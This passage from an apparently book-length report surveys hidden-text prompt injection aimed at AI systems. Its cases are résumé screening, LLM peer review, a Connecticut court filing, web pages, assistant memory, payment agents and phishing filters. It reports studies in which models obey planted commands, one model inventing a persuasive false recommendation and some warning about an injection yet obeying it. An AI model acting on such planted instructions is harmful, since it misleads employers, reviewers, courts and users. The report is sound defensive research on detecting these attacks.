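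The advantage shrank as more candidates cheated. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, hardly anyone gained once about eight in ten had added the sentence. Part of this is arithmetic, because one candidate can move up only if others move down. If a model always ranked cheats above honest candidates, a lone cheat would gain 4.5 places on average, each of five cheats 2.5, and each of eight only one. But about two-thirds of the eight would still move up a little, whereas the measured success rate was close to zero. The model therefore seems to have largely stopped favoring résumés with the sentence when almost all of them contained it.

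Honest applicants can't count on the trick defeating itself unless it becomes far more common than any of the platforms has measured. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a cheat in a pool of ten applicants is the only one 91% of the time.

It is unclear how well these results apply to real hiring. All the invented résumés followed one template, the experiment defined quality as years of experience, and employers usually rank more than ten people. Newer models have since replaced both models tested. The experiment also covered only hidden praise and commands, while more than nine in ten of the flagged hireEZ résumés contained hidden keywords or experience. Hidden keywords or experience might work better because they match the criteria a screening system uses, or they might add little for applicants who already list most of the right skills in visible text.

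Evidence from real applications is anecdotal. One graduate told reporters that she got one interview from about 60 applications with her ordinary résumé, but six interviews, and then a job, from about 30 with hidden prompts. However, she sent the two versions at different times, perhaps to different kinds of employer, and applicants who saw no change are unlikely to make the news. Built In's *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won't Fool Hiring Algorithms* reports that recruiters say the prompts don't influence their software, though recruiters have an interest in discouraging them. ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer told Fortune (2024) that white text might account for 10% or 15% of the variability between accepted and rejected résumés, but the article doesn't explain the basis for that estimate.

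### Recommendations that a recruiter might believe

Many recruiters still look at the candidates the software recommends and may notice that one can't do the job, but a persuasive explanation from the model makes them less likely to notice. Wirth (2026), in *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, asked two versions of Qwen 3 30B to choose among three invented applicants for a data science job and write a recommendation. The weakest applicant had a business degree and had worked only as a supermarket cashier. Both versions chose a woman with a doctorate in computational linguistics when there was no hidden text, but recommended the cashier when his CV contained a hidden command.

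The standard version invented experience with Python that his CV didn't mention, which a recruiter could discover by comparing the two documents. The reasoning version, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, produced a better argument, that he would fit in best because the job was in Mannheim and he was a native German speaker. He did speak German, so checking the letter against the CV would not expose the manipulation. When the hidden text called for more absurd arguments, such as presenting a mediocre grade as a strength, the reasoning version revealed the manipulation by writing that the CV's basic skills were "reframed as" something better.

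Wirth presents this as a demonstration with one CV and one family of models, and does not measure how often either kind of answer occurs. But it suggests that a recruiter should read the CV before reading the model's recommendation, for the same reason that a doctor should look at the scan before seeing the model's answer.

### Keeping the applicant's words out of the instructions

A screening system could also let the model read the hidden text but keep it from obeying any instructions there. *ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) presents an open-source program that tries this. The program first removes everything a reader would not see, then clears away invisible characters and letters from other alphabets, and then blanks out phrases that sound like commands. It puts the remaining text between markers, and the employer's instructions tell the model to treat that text as information about the candidate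 and never as an order. The program also deletes any such markers from the résumé itself, so an applicant can't close the section early.

Barach tested the detector on 104 synthetic documents, 72 of which contained commands, hidden in eight ways or left in plain view. It found 68 of the 72 and raised no false alarms on the 32 clean documents, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 94.4%. Manipulated documents made up more than two-thirds of this test but only about 1% of the hireEZ data, so the precision doesn't apply there. A detector that wrongly flagged 9% of honest résumés would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 32 clean documents. At that rate, it would raise about 890 false alarms in the test with 10,000 résumés.

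The study's main finding is that the markers alone stopped every attack, while 16.7% of attacks succeeded against the three filters without markers. But Barach used a short program in place of a language model, and wrote it to obey commands outside the markers and ignore those inside, so the markers could not fail. Barach acknowledges that a real model would follow the markers only partially, but argues that the study still shows they are better than filters. That ranking depends on the same assumption, and only tests with real models could confirm it.

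Markers also don't help against hidden keywords, because the model is supposed to treat a candidate's skills as information and will treat false ones the same way. Removing text that a reader wouldn't see does help, whatever its content. It is also simpler than detection, because an employer doesn't have to accuse anybody. ResumeShield can do this for web-style documents but not yet for PDFs, the format in which Zhang and colleagues found their cases.

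All four documents that the detector missed contained reworded commands in plain view. Barach sees a dilemma for the applicant. Rewording a command gets it past a filter that looks for familiar phrases, but hiding it is suspicious, and a recruiter may read it if it is left visible. The dilemma exists only if somebody opens the file. Tom Oliver, the applicant whose white text Taylor discovered, told reporters that he had tried it because he thought no human was reviewing résumés at that stage, in which case visible text would have worked equally well.

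An invented job in ordinary black type would also escape the dilemma. The page and the extracted text would match, so comparing them would find nothing, and the employer would have to ask for references or test the skill. People could lie on résumés before software read them, and recruiters at least have a chance to notice a claim they can see.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In the pixel attacks on ballots and medical images, the attacker computes the gradient, the direction of change that raises a model's error fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that attackers outside universities rarely do this, because simple tactics work. Researchers can also compute text attacks by adjusting a string of characters until it reliably gets the output they want from a particular model, and the resulting string usually looks like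 gibberish.

Zhang and colleagues found no such string among the 2,030 flagged résumés. All the hidden text was in readable language, written by hand or copied. This supports the claim for hiring. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that attackers choose the easiest method that will work, which explains the finding well. An applicant can easily add white text, whereas computing a string for an employer's model would normally require knowing which model it is and having a way to test attempts on it or a similar one.

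The evidence behind the original claim is more mixed. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also examined data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages and passed them to experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small number the team studied more closely, attackers had used old tricks, which *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) lists as blurring, cropping and misspelling.

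But the team looked only at pages on which the detector was unsure. A well-computed perturbation can leave a model confident in its wrong answer, as Goodfellow and colleagues found with handwritten digits, and a page altered in that way would never have reached the experts. On the slides for their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues answer their own question about real attackers with "We cannot prove it (yet)." The hireEZ study may have missed such attacks too. Its rule-based detector asks a language model whether a hidden passage is an attempt at manipulation, and the model might classify a meaningless string as a file-conversion error, a possibility the researchers didn't test.

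A more recent paper, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), repeats the claim for software that detects network intruders, where attackers normally can't see or query the model. Job applicants are in much the same position. But someone who wants to alter ballots could study a published classifier and would stand to gain far more than a job interview, so applicants' behavior is a poor guide to what that attacker would do.

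Résumés with hidden text weaken the objection by Gilmer and colleagues, who in 2018 found no compelling case of an attacker who needed a change to go unseen. Applicants hide the text because a recruiter may open the file. Natalie Park, a recruiter in North Carolina, rejects applicants she catches doing this. She told reporters that she finds hidden text almost every week.

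## Hidden instructions in scientific papers and a court filing

Some researchers have tried the job applicants' trick on the people who review their papers. Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference normally asks a few other specialists to review it and recommend a decision. Reviewing takes hours and seldom pays anything, so some reviewers give the paper to a language model and submit what it writes, often against the rules. An author who expects this can hide an instruction for the model in the paper. Employers choose their own screening software, but a conference may be exposed to this attack even if it has forbidden reviewers to use language models.

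### Eighteen manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that authors had hidden such instructions in papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, usually before peer review. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2026) searched the site for typical wording and found 18 affected papers, one more than the newspaper had. Ten contained instructions for the model to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The hidden text in the other three outlined a whole review, with strengths to praise and a few trivial weaknesses to mention.

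The 18 papers don't show how common hidden instructions are. A search for known phrases misses instructions that are worded differently, and an author can hide an instruction in the version sent to reviewers, then delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published papers, so the tactic may have been limited to computer science, or just new.

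Authors have some reason to expect that a model will read their paper. Lin cites an estimate that language models had substantially altered 6.5% to 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT appeared. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) cites a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools when reviewing. Of 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

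### The claim that the prompts were traps

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. By that reasoning, the text can affect only reviewers who break the rules and goes unnoticed by honest ones.

Lin replies that a real trap would not benefit the person who sets it. An instruction to review a different paper would expose a careless reviewer just as well, yet the hidden texts consistently asked for praise. A request for praise is also a poor trap because a glowing review could come from a human who liked the paper.

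Lin does not accuse the researchers of deliberate fraud. Many of the instructions are nearly identical, which suggests that researchers copied them from one another, perhaps without much thought. Whether or not the instructions worked, Lin classes them as a questionable research practice, a lesser offence than fabrication or plagiarism. ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, has since gone further, and its 2026 policy treats hidden instructions to language models as research misconduct, according to Li and colleagues.

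### What the model would have written anyway

Measuring the effect of hidden text requires comparing a model's reviews of the same paper with and without it. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Each model reviewed the papers unaltered, then with an added request for high scores, and then with one for low scores. The table gives the share of papers that each of six models rated "borderline accept" or better. Human reviewers gave such ratings 43% of the time.

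| Model | Nothing added | Request for high scores | Request for low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral Medium | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 90% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Four of these models accepted every paper when the added text asked for high scores. One of them, Mistral Medium, already accepted 99% of papers without the request, so an author who hid it would gain only one percentage point. The same request raised GPT-5-mini's acceptance rate by 46 points. Keuper writes that many models accept more than 95% of papers without such a request, but only two of the ten did so, though seven were more lenient than the human reviewers.

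Mistral Medium did follow the added text, since its ratings fell to zero when the text requested low scores. A request for high scores could barely raise its ratings because they were already near the maximum. Although an author has no reason to request low scores, doing so helps researchers distinguish a model that ignores added text from one that already rates everything highly.

DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 32B barely reacted to either request. They also gave ratings that don't exist on ICLR's scale in 56% to 70% of cases. Keuper suggests that models that follow instructions precisely may be easier to manipulate. A careless reviewer would probably avoid models that don't, since their output doesn't fit the review form.

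Models that score papers too generously are a problem for peer review even when nobody hides anything. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of ICLR reviews in which reviewers who used AI gave scores about 0.14 points higher than others gave the same papers. This is a fault in the reviewing rather than the work of an outsider. Authors can also influence a model openly. *When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI reviewers favoured prestigious institutions, penalised cautious writing and gave way to confident replies that offered no evidence.

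### Experiments that disagree

Keuper added the requests before the text of a paper that software had already converted, rather than hiding them in a PDF, so the experiment shows what a model does once it has received the text. In a separate test, ChatGPT and two extraction tools picked up white or tiny text from a PDF, while Google's Gemini website and a tool that reads pictures of pages did not. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *Publish to Perish*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether it could see their hidden text, it confirmed that it could. Both tests date from 2025, and companies can change how their services read files without announcing it.

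Collu and colleagues also tested five of the instructions that Lin had found. They hid each one in two papers that ICLR had rejected and asked GPT-4o for reviews. The instructions had no measurable effect on the ratings. Even without them, GPT-4o rated the two rejected papers at about 8 out of 10. Collu and colleagues conclude that the instructions in the real papers did not meaningfully affect peer review, but a test of two papers and one model is too small to support that. Nobody knows which models the actual reviewers used.

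The team's own, more carefully designed instructions did work. Across 26 rejected papers, the best of them raised GPT-4o's average rating from 7.93 to 9.79. The team also tested it on two of the papers with other models. It raised the average from 6.40 to 9.39 with OpenAI's o3, but only from 7.23 to 7.78 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Li and colleagues ran a larger test in May 2026, with 898 papers and 12 models. Their instruction repeated the most common wording on Lin's list, which had appeared in seven of the 18 papers. They hid it with an altered font, so that a reader saw an ordinary line, such as a copyright notice, while software extracted the instruction. Unlike white text, this method leaves no visible gap on the page.

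They then counted how many of the papers that a model had rated below 8 without the hidden text reached 8 with it. The next table gives some of their results for papers submitted to ICLR in 2023. The last column is the product of the other two, which is the share of all papers that the hidden text lifted to 8.

| Model | Rated below 8 at first | Of these, lifted to 8 or more | Share of all papers |
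|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.7% | 91.9% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29.5% | 69.4% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.3% | 70.9% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 4.9% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.7% | 46.2% | 4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 52.7% | 7.6% | 4% |

An author would gain about as little from the hidden command with GPT-5.4 as with Qwen3-235B. GPT-5.4 mostly didn't follow it, and Qwen3-235B often did but gave 91% of the papers an 8 or more even without it.

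Even the low figure for GPT-5.4 may be too high. Li and colleagues selected papers that had scored below 8 the first time, and a few of these might score higher on a second review even without hidden text. The team limited this effect by setting the models to vary as little as possible, but reviewing the unaltered papers a second time would show how much of the rise is due to chance.

The results also varied between conferences. With GPT-4o-mini, the command raised 94% of the low-rated NeurIPS papers to a rating of 8 or more, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025. Collu's finding that the authors' own instructions had no effect therefore applies to GPT-4o on two papers, not to language models in general.

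Three of these studies tested GPT-5-mini and got very different results. In Keuper's test, a simple request raised the model's acceptance rate from 54% to 100%. In Li and colleagues' test, the hidden command raised only 7% to 8% of the low-rated papers to a rating of 8. Zhu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the later benchmark, used 1,441 papers and found that a general command raised the ratings only slightly.

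The tests differ in several ways that could explain this. Keuper asked plainly for high scores, placed the request ahead of the paper and counted a score of 6 as acceptance. Zhu's team told the model to examine weaknesses as carefully as strengths, and gave it an example paper for each possible rating. Their general command had little or no effect on GPT-5-mini, but hidden text aimed at particular fields of the review form changed its ratings and the weaknesses it listed.

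*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest success rates. In the preprint, ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Search Engine Journal reports higher figures from the version published in *Scientometrics* in July 2026, which used 100 papers. In that version, instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task, or to send the reviewer to an outside web page each succeeded more than 98% of the time. Search Engine Journal gives no figure for instructions to write a negative review, so the two sets of figures may cover different mixes of instructions.

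The same 98% success rate can reflect very different effects of a hidden instruction. A model seldom refuses to review a paper, so the hidden text causes nearly every refusal. But if a model already reviews 94% of papers positively, most of its positive reviews would have been positive without the instruction. Occasionally the output itself shows the hidden text's influence. Cursor's *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective* describes a test in which the AI search service Perplexity repeated the hidden sentence word for word in its review.

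The studies also differ on where hidden text works best. Torrielli and colleagues found that instructions near the start of a paper had the most influence. Li and colleagues found that the end worked best for Gemini 3 Flash, and a command there raised the score of 91% of low-rated papers. An author can't know which model a reviewer will use, so the effect is hard to predict.

A higher rating from one model also does not decide whether a paper is accepted. If one of four reviewers pastes in a model's review and the hidden text adds 1.9 points to its rating, the paper's average rises by less than half a point. That could matter for a borderline paper, but it would not get a paper accepted if the other three reviewers want to reject it.

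### Hidden text from the organisers

A hidden instruction can reveal who used a language model if it asks for something no person would write. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used this method in 2026, and its organisers describe it in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive policy had to work under the ban.

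The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling a language model to include both phrases in its review. A reviewer who read the paper and wrote the review personally would have no reason to use them.

The dictionary contains

170,000 × 169,999 / 2 ≈ 14.4 billion

possible pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is below one in ten billion. An honest review can still contain several of the phrases by accident. Suppose it contains five. These form ten pairs, so the chance that the paper's two phrases are both among them is ten in 14.4 billion, or about one in 1.4 billion. The conference received roughly 80,000 reviews. If all of them were honest and contained five of the phrases, the chance of even one false match would be about one in 18,000.

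The organisers put the family-wise error rate for the reviews under the ban at 0.0001, which means a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly flagging at least one review in the whole set. Software that tries to recognise AI-written text from its style raises far more false alarms. Collu and colleagues cite one such detector that wrongly flagged more than 20% of honest reviews, which could mean some 16,000 false accusations among 80,000. The random draw avoids this problem because it requires no assumption about how people write.

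The search found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. A person checked every match, partly to make sure the reviewer hadn't just mentioned the hidden text. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews. They also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews, along with everything they had written.

Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were reviewing in return for the conference considering a paper of their own. The organisers rejected all 497 papers tied to these reviewers, about 2% of all submissions, without further review. (They at first gave the number of these reviewers as 506 and corrected it on 26 March.)

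The 795 reviews are probably only part of the violations. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but not always. Reviewers could also find and remove the text or rewrite the model's review, and the method was public for almost the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues say they may have caught only the most careless people, who gave a model the PDF and pasted in its answer. They make no claim about the quality of the flagged reviews or anyone's intentions. The error rate of 0.0001 covers accidental matches and does not measure how much of a review the model wrote.

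This trap meets the standard that Lin set for the authors. The hidden text favoured no paper, and ICML acted only on reviews by people who had agreed to the ban. Rejecting a paper did, however, also punish any co-authors who had not agreed to it. The trap also came from the organisers, who decide how the reviewing works, rather than from an outsider.

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, adopted a similar method for its 2026 meeting and drew more resistance. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who wrote that a trap which "presumes bad faith corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, argued that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are where the failure is visible, and that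 hidden prompts won't solve the larger problems of peer review.

A more practical danger is that reviewers will penalise authors for hidden text they did not add. Auer converted a paper from PDF to Word, saw the hidden text and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put it there. He changed his mind only after he found similar text in a second paper and read an online discussion among other reviewers. Some reviewers may never have learned that the authors were not responsible. The organisers say they have told everyone who asked not to penalise the authors.

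Nihar Shah, who ran the ICML operation and shared the method with NeurIPS, says the method is feasible and that researchers gave it "overwhelming support". He says they were tired of colleagues who pasted in AI-written reviews without any effort.

ICML's tiny error rate may not apply to NeurIPS. The telltale phrases quoted in The Transmitter are ordinary, such as "The claims of the paper", and Atito saw the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If every paper carried the same common phrases, a human reviewer could easily write them by chance. The NeurIPS committee declined to discuss the details because doing so would make the method less effective.

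### The Connecticut filing

Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against a chain of weight-loss clinics, filed a motion in a Connecticut court on 24 July 2026. It contained instructions in white, three-point type that told any AI model reading the document to agree with it. The court found them within a few days.

The court didn't need any software to find the hidden text. 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* reports that someone working for the court noticed more white space than in Elliott's other filings. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, say the judge, Walter Spader Jr., noticed it while reading the case file on paper. Either way, the court was a little lucky that the hidden text left a visible gap on the page. The doctored font that Li and colleagues used would have filled that space with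 harmless words.

According to Search Engine Journal, the court ordered Elliott on 31 July to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He still filed two more documents with hidden text on 4 August, the morning of the hearing. One contained an invisible greeting and the other a concealed link to a cartoon video.

Elliott said he had been auditing the court to find out whether a machine was reading his filings, and that the later messages were jokes. He told 404 Media that the instruction had only two possible results: if the court used no AI, nobody would ever find the text, and if it did, the text would reveal this. His defence resembles some authors' defence of their hidden prompts and has the same weakness. An audit needs only a harmless mark in the output, but Elliott's text asked for a result in his favour.

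The court does not use AI to review filings, so the text influenced no ruling. Spader still punished Elliott. He wrote in his decision of 6 August, "The wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection*). The court and the other side both read a filing, and both must be able to rely on it containing only what they can see. Spader compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge, which a party may not send because the opponent has no chance to answer it. The text could also have affected the opponent's lawyers if they used AI to read the filing.

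Connecticut had recently adopted a rule on AI in court that required lawyers and litigants to check a model's output for errors such as invented cases. The rule contained nothing about people who tamper with a model's input, so Spader relied on the duty of candour and on the court's general power to protect its own proceedings. Bush and Gray describe the decision as apparently the first in the United States to punish such an attack on a court.

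The case shows that a procedure can lose its integrity without producing a wrong result. Elliott secretly addressed a reader whom the other side didn't know about, which breaks the rules of a trial even if the message is never read. No automated output was wrong here, and the dispute will presumably end as it would have without the hidden text.

It is also practical to punish the attempt, because proving that hidden text changed a decision requires knowing what the decision would have been without it. Researchers can have a model review the same paper with and without the hidden text, but a court or a journal rarely has a clean version to compare. A court that had to show an effect before acting might therefore seldom be able to act. When 404 Media gave Elliott's motion to ChatGPT, the output was a ruling against him and included a statement that the instruction had been noticed and ignored.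 That test is little evidence about any other model, and the outlet reports no trial with the text removed.

The penalty was mild. Elliott may continue his lawsuit and use AI to prepare his documents, but he has to file them on paper. White text leaves no ink on the page, so software that reads a scan gets only what a person can see. Elliott objected that pale grey text could survive printing and scanning, but such text would also appear on the judge's paper copy.

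## Web pages and emails written to steer AI assistants

The Connecticut court found Elliott's hidden text because somebody read the document. People usually ask an AI assistant to summarise a web page so that they don't have to read it, so a company or fraudster needs little skill at hiding text to influence the summary. White text on a white background is enough. Black text at the bottom of a long page may work just as well, because only the page's other visitors are likely to notice it.

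Some assistants also keep notes about their users between conversations, and some, known as agents, can browse websites and make payments. Text on a web page could then affect answers weeks later, or cost the user money before any answer appears.

### How the page and the model's text come apart

When someone opens a web page, the server sends the browser headers, which are short technical notes, and the page's file. The file contains the text, markup for headings and links, programmers' comments, data for search engines, and style rules that set the size, colour and position of each piece of text. The browser uses all this to draw the page, but much of it never appears on the screen.

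Software that prepares a web page for a language model can pass on the server's full response, only the file, the text without its markup, or a snapshot of the page after loading it in a browser. Each version contains different text, and only the snapshot comes close to what a person would see.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion archived web addresses for about 4,000 phrases typical of such attacks and reviewed the matches. Including pages from two other search services, they found 15,387 instructions to AI systems. About 70% were in headers, comments or data that browsers never display. Of the 4,608 in the ordinary body of a page, about a third were gone when the team visited, and only 236 were visible. The team classes 87% of all the instructions as invisible. This may be slightly too high, because it includes text with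 a contrast below 4.5 to 1, a threshold from accessibility guidelines, and most people can read somewhat fainter text.

Such pages are rare. A search for known phrases found 9,676 in the main archive, about one page in 124,000, though it will have missed others. Website owners used most of the instructions to make data-collecting software produce nonsense, to forbid the reuse of their content, or to expose automated visitors, not to mislead people who read summaries. About a tenth promoted a product, source or job candidate, or demanded a positive review. Google scanned the same archive and found mostly pranks, search promotion and unsophisticated experiments. It reports a 32% rise in malicious instructions between November 2025 and February 2026, but gives no absolute numbers.

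To test whether models follow these instructions, Khodayari's team asked 13 models to summarise 100 of the pages in all four versions. The models followed the instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with the page's file, 1.1% with the snapshot and 0.2% with the full response. Because some models could not handle the longer versions, 20% of runs with the file and 26% with the full response gave no usable answer. Leaving those runs out raises the rates only to about 1.4% and 0.3%, so the failures don't explain why models followed the instruction most often with plain text. The team's explanation is that markup gives the model clues that text is hidden, and without it a hidden instruction looks like an ordinary sentence. A provider that strips the markup therefore also removes evidence of tampering.

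Small models followed 8% of the instructions in plain text. Commercial models followed 0.6% across all versions and pointed out the instruction in a quarter of runs. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and obeyed it anyway. The sample mixed all kinds of instructions, including some with results that readers would easily spot, such as a summary made of random numbers. These rates are therefore a poor guide to promotional text, which readers are less likely to notice.

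### Statements planted in an assistant's memory

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that some companies add a second request, which asks the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future. Microsoft examined 60 days of AI-related links from email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in industries that included health and finance. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Free tools can add such buttons to a website, and their makers advertise them as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

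The second request is in the link, not the text of the page, and the assistant receives it as the user's own message. Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages therefore doesn't help. The user can often see the request in the chat window or by hovering over the button, but has little reason to read it when the button is labelled as a summary.

*Hidden in Memory* describes in simple notation how such a request can affect later answers. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) uses M for the notes an assistant has stored and U for the user's message, including anything attached to it. The assistant may write new notes, W(U, M), so that its memory becomes

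M′ = M ∪ W(U, M).

In a later session the user sends a new message, U′. The software retrieves notes, R(U′, M′), and the model generates the answer

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′)).

The second formula includes the note but not the original web page. Suppose the note describes a bookkeeping service as a trusted source. When the user asks about invoicing software weeks later, the model may receive the note along with the question, and the note may not show that the company wrote it. According to *PersistBench* (2026), many systems give the model every note in each new session rather than selecting among them. In such a system, the note would be present even when the user asks for a recipe.

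A planted note can affect every later conversation until somebody deletes it, whereas a misleading summary normally affects just one. A user who gets a strange recommendation in May is unlikely to connect it with a button they clicked in March.

Microsoft counted attempts and does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the statement, or whether any answer changed. It writes that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours reported earlier no longer occurred. Its story of a finance chief who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. The count comes from Microsoft alone and excludes buttons whose links were never emailed.

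Laboratory tests show that planted notes can change how an assistant answers. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), two of five models saved a planted line as the user's preference every time, then left critical information out of most later answers. Most of these omissions came with no sign that anything was missing. The planted line can be as innocuous as a preference for short answers. If an assistant drops a safety warning to keep an answer short, a user who checks every sentence will find no error, because nothing stated is false. In another test, two models with neutral memory never chose an option for the user without mentioning the trade-off. After someone planted a preference, they chose without mentioning it in 80% to 95% of answers.

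A long history of ordinary use may make planted notes less effective. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tested five memory systems that already held notes from about 50 harmless sessions. Planted notes reached later tasks less often than in systems without that history, because the systems could retrieve other notes instead, but they still reached later tasks in four of the five. The same reduction can't be expected in a system that gives the model every note each time.

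### Two frauds tested on 26 models

In July 2026, the security company Zscaler published *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, which describes two fraudulent websites and reports tests of both on 26 language models. Zscaler is the only source for the tests.

One site posed as the documentation for a software library. It used text hidden off the edge of the page, and data meant for search engines, to claim that developers had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler built an agent that could browse and pay, gave it no spending limit, and tested it without real money. The agent paid when it ran on four of the models tested: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

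It is unclear how much the hidden text contributed. The visible page asked human developers for the same payment, and Zscaler does not report testing the models without the hidden text, so some of the four might have paid anyway. The fraudster's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the amount the site demanded, so they are not evidence that the site deceived anyone's agent.

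The other site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, under a similar address. Hidden text presented it as the official site. Zscaler asked the models which sites they could trust for DeBank, and varied what else they received:

| What the model received | Models that rated the fake site genuine |
|---|---|
| The fake site alone | 1 of 26 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |
| The fake site and other web pages, but not the real site | 1 of 26 (GPT-5.4) |
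| The fake site and the real site | 0 of 26 |

Zscaler concludes that giving a model the real site as a reference improves the result, but the counts alone are weak support for this. If each model still had a 1 in 26 chance of error with the reference, all 26 would get it right about 36% of the time ((25/26)^26 ≈ 0.36). The models that failed in these tests also have successors, which may do better or worse.

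### What a trusted reference can settle

A better argument for the reference than the counts is that only one answer to which address belongs to DeBank is right, and the fraudster can't alter the real site. Once the user or the provider has established which site is real, the hidden text on the fake one is irrelevant to that question. But they have to establish it without relying on the suspect pages, for example from a bookmark or an earlier contract. In the test, Zscaler supplied the real site, whereas a user who asks an assistant to find it is asking for the information that the fraudster is trying to falsify.

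An agent can't compare the payment fraud's website with a real one, because the library is fake. If the agent looks for a second source, it may find another by the same fraudster, whose ten code repositories link to similar websites. Agreement between sources proves little if one person controls them all, as with false meter readings in a power grid. A list of libraries that the developer's employer has approved would be a better check, since the fraudster can't add to it.

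References are even less useful for checking the companies in Microsoft's report. They can confirm that a company exists and owns a particular website, but not that its product is the best. The planted note also takes the place of a reference, because the company wrote its own name into what looks like the user's list of trusted sources.

Even a site with the right address can contain unreliable material. Microsoft warns that an assistant that trusts a site may also trust the comments and forum posts on it. In Khodayari's collection, about a fifth of the instructions were in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements.

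### Emails padded with harmless text

Senders of phishing emails do the reverse, showing the recipient the fraud and hiding harmless text meant for the filter that decides whether to deliver the message.

*Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*, by Bertiger and Wescott, described two such emails in May 2026. One was a fake notice about cloud storage, padded with size-zero text from a real Adidas newsletter. The other posed as a health insurance announcement and contained a passage from a romance novel, in almost the same colour as the background. The senders presumably hoped that enough innocent text would outweigh the suspicious parts. Sublime Security, the email security company where both researchers work, caught both messages. Wescott had seen a few dozen cases that week, but told IT Brew, "We did not see it work". This is only mildly reassuring,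 because a company can't count the padded emails that its software misses.

Padding is an old trick against spam filters, and Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* had already found it widely used in malicious email. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters seen in over a million* (2026), from Barracuda, another email security company, reports more than a million padded phishing emails between April and July 2026. Barracuda is the only source for that number. It claims that the padding can also mislead language models, but gives no success rate.

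A fraudster can get more phishing emails past a detector without hiding anything in them. In *Evaluating Adversarial LLM Rewriting Attacks* (2026), a university poster, adding harmless words at the start of phishing emails raised the number that one detector missed from 3 to 41 in every thousand. When a language model rewrote the emails in polished business prose, the detector missed 120 in every thousand.

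In September, Microsoft (2026) reported on a search for hidden AI instructions in email. Its software looked for a range of invisible characters that security researchers had used to hide such instructions. The daily number of matches jumped from about 21,000 to more than 1.3 million on 9 February 2026 and later peaked at 2.37 million. But the sampled messages contained no instructions to an AI. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" to hide them from filters that look for those words. Other signals, such as the sender's reputation, were enough for Microsoft to flag more than 99% of the messages, which would have left fewer than 24,000 unflagged on the busiest day.

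### One email for two readers

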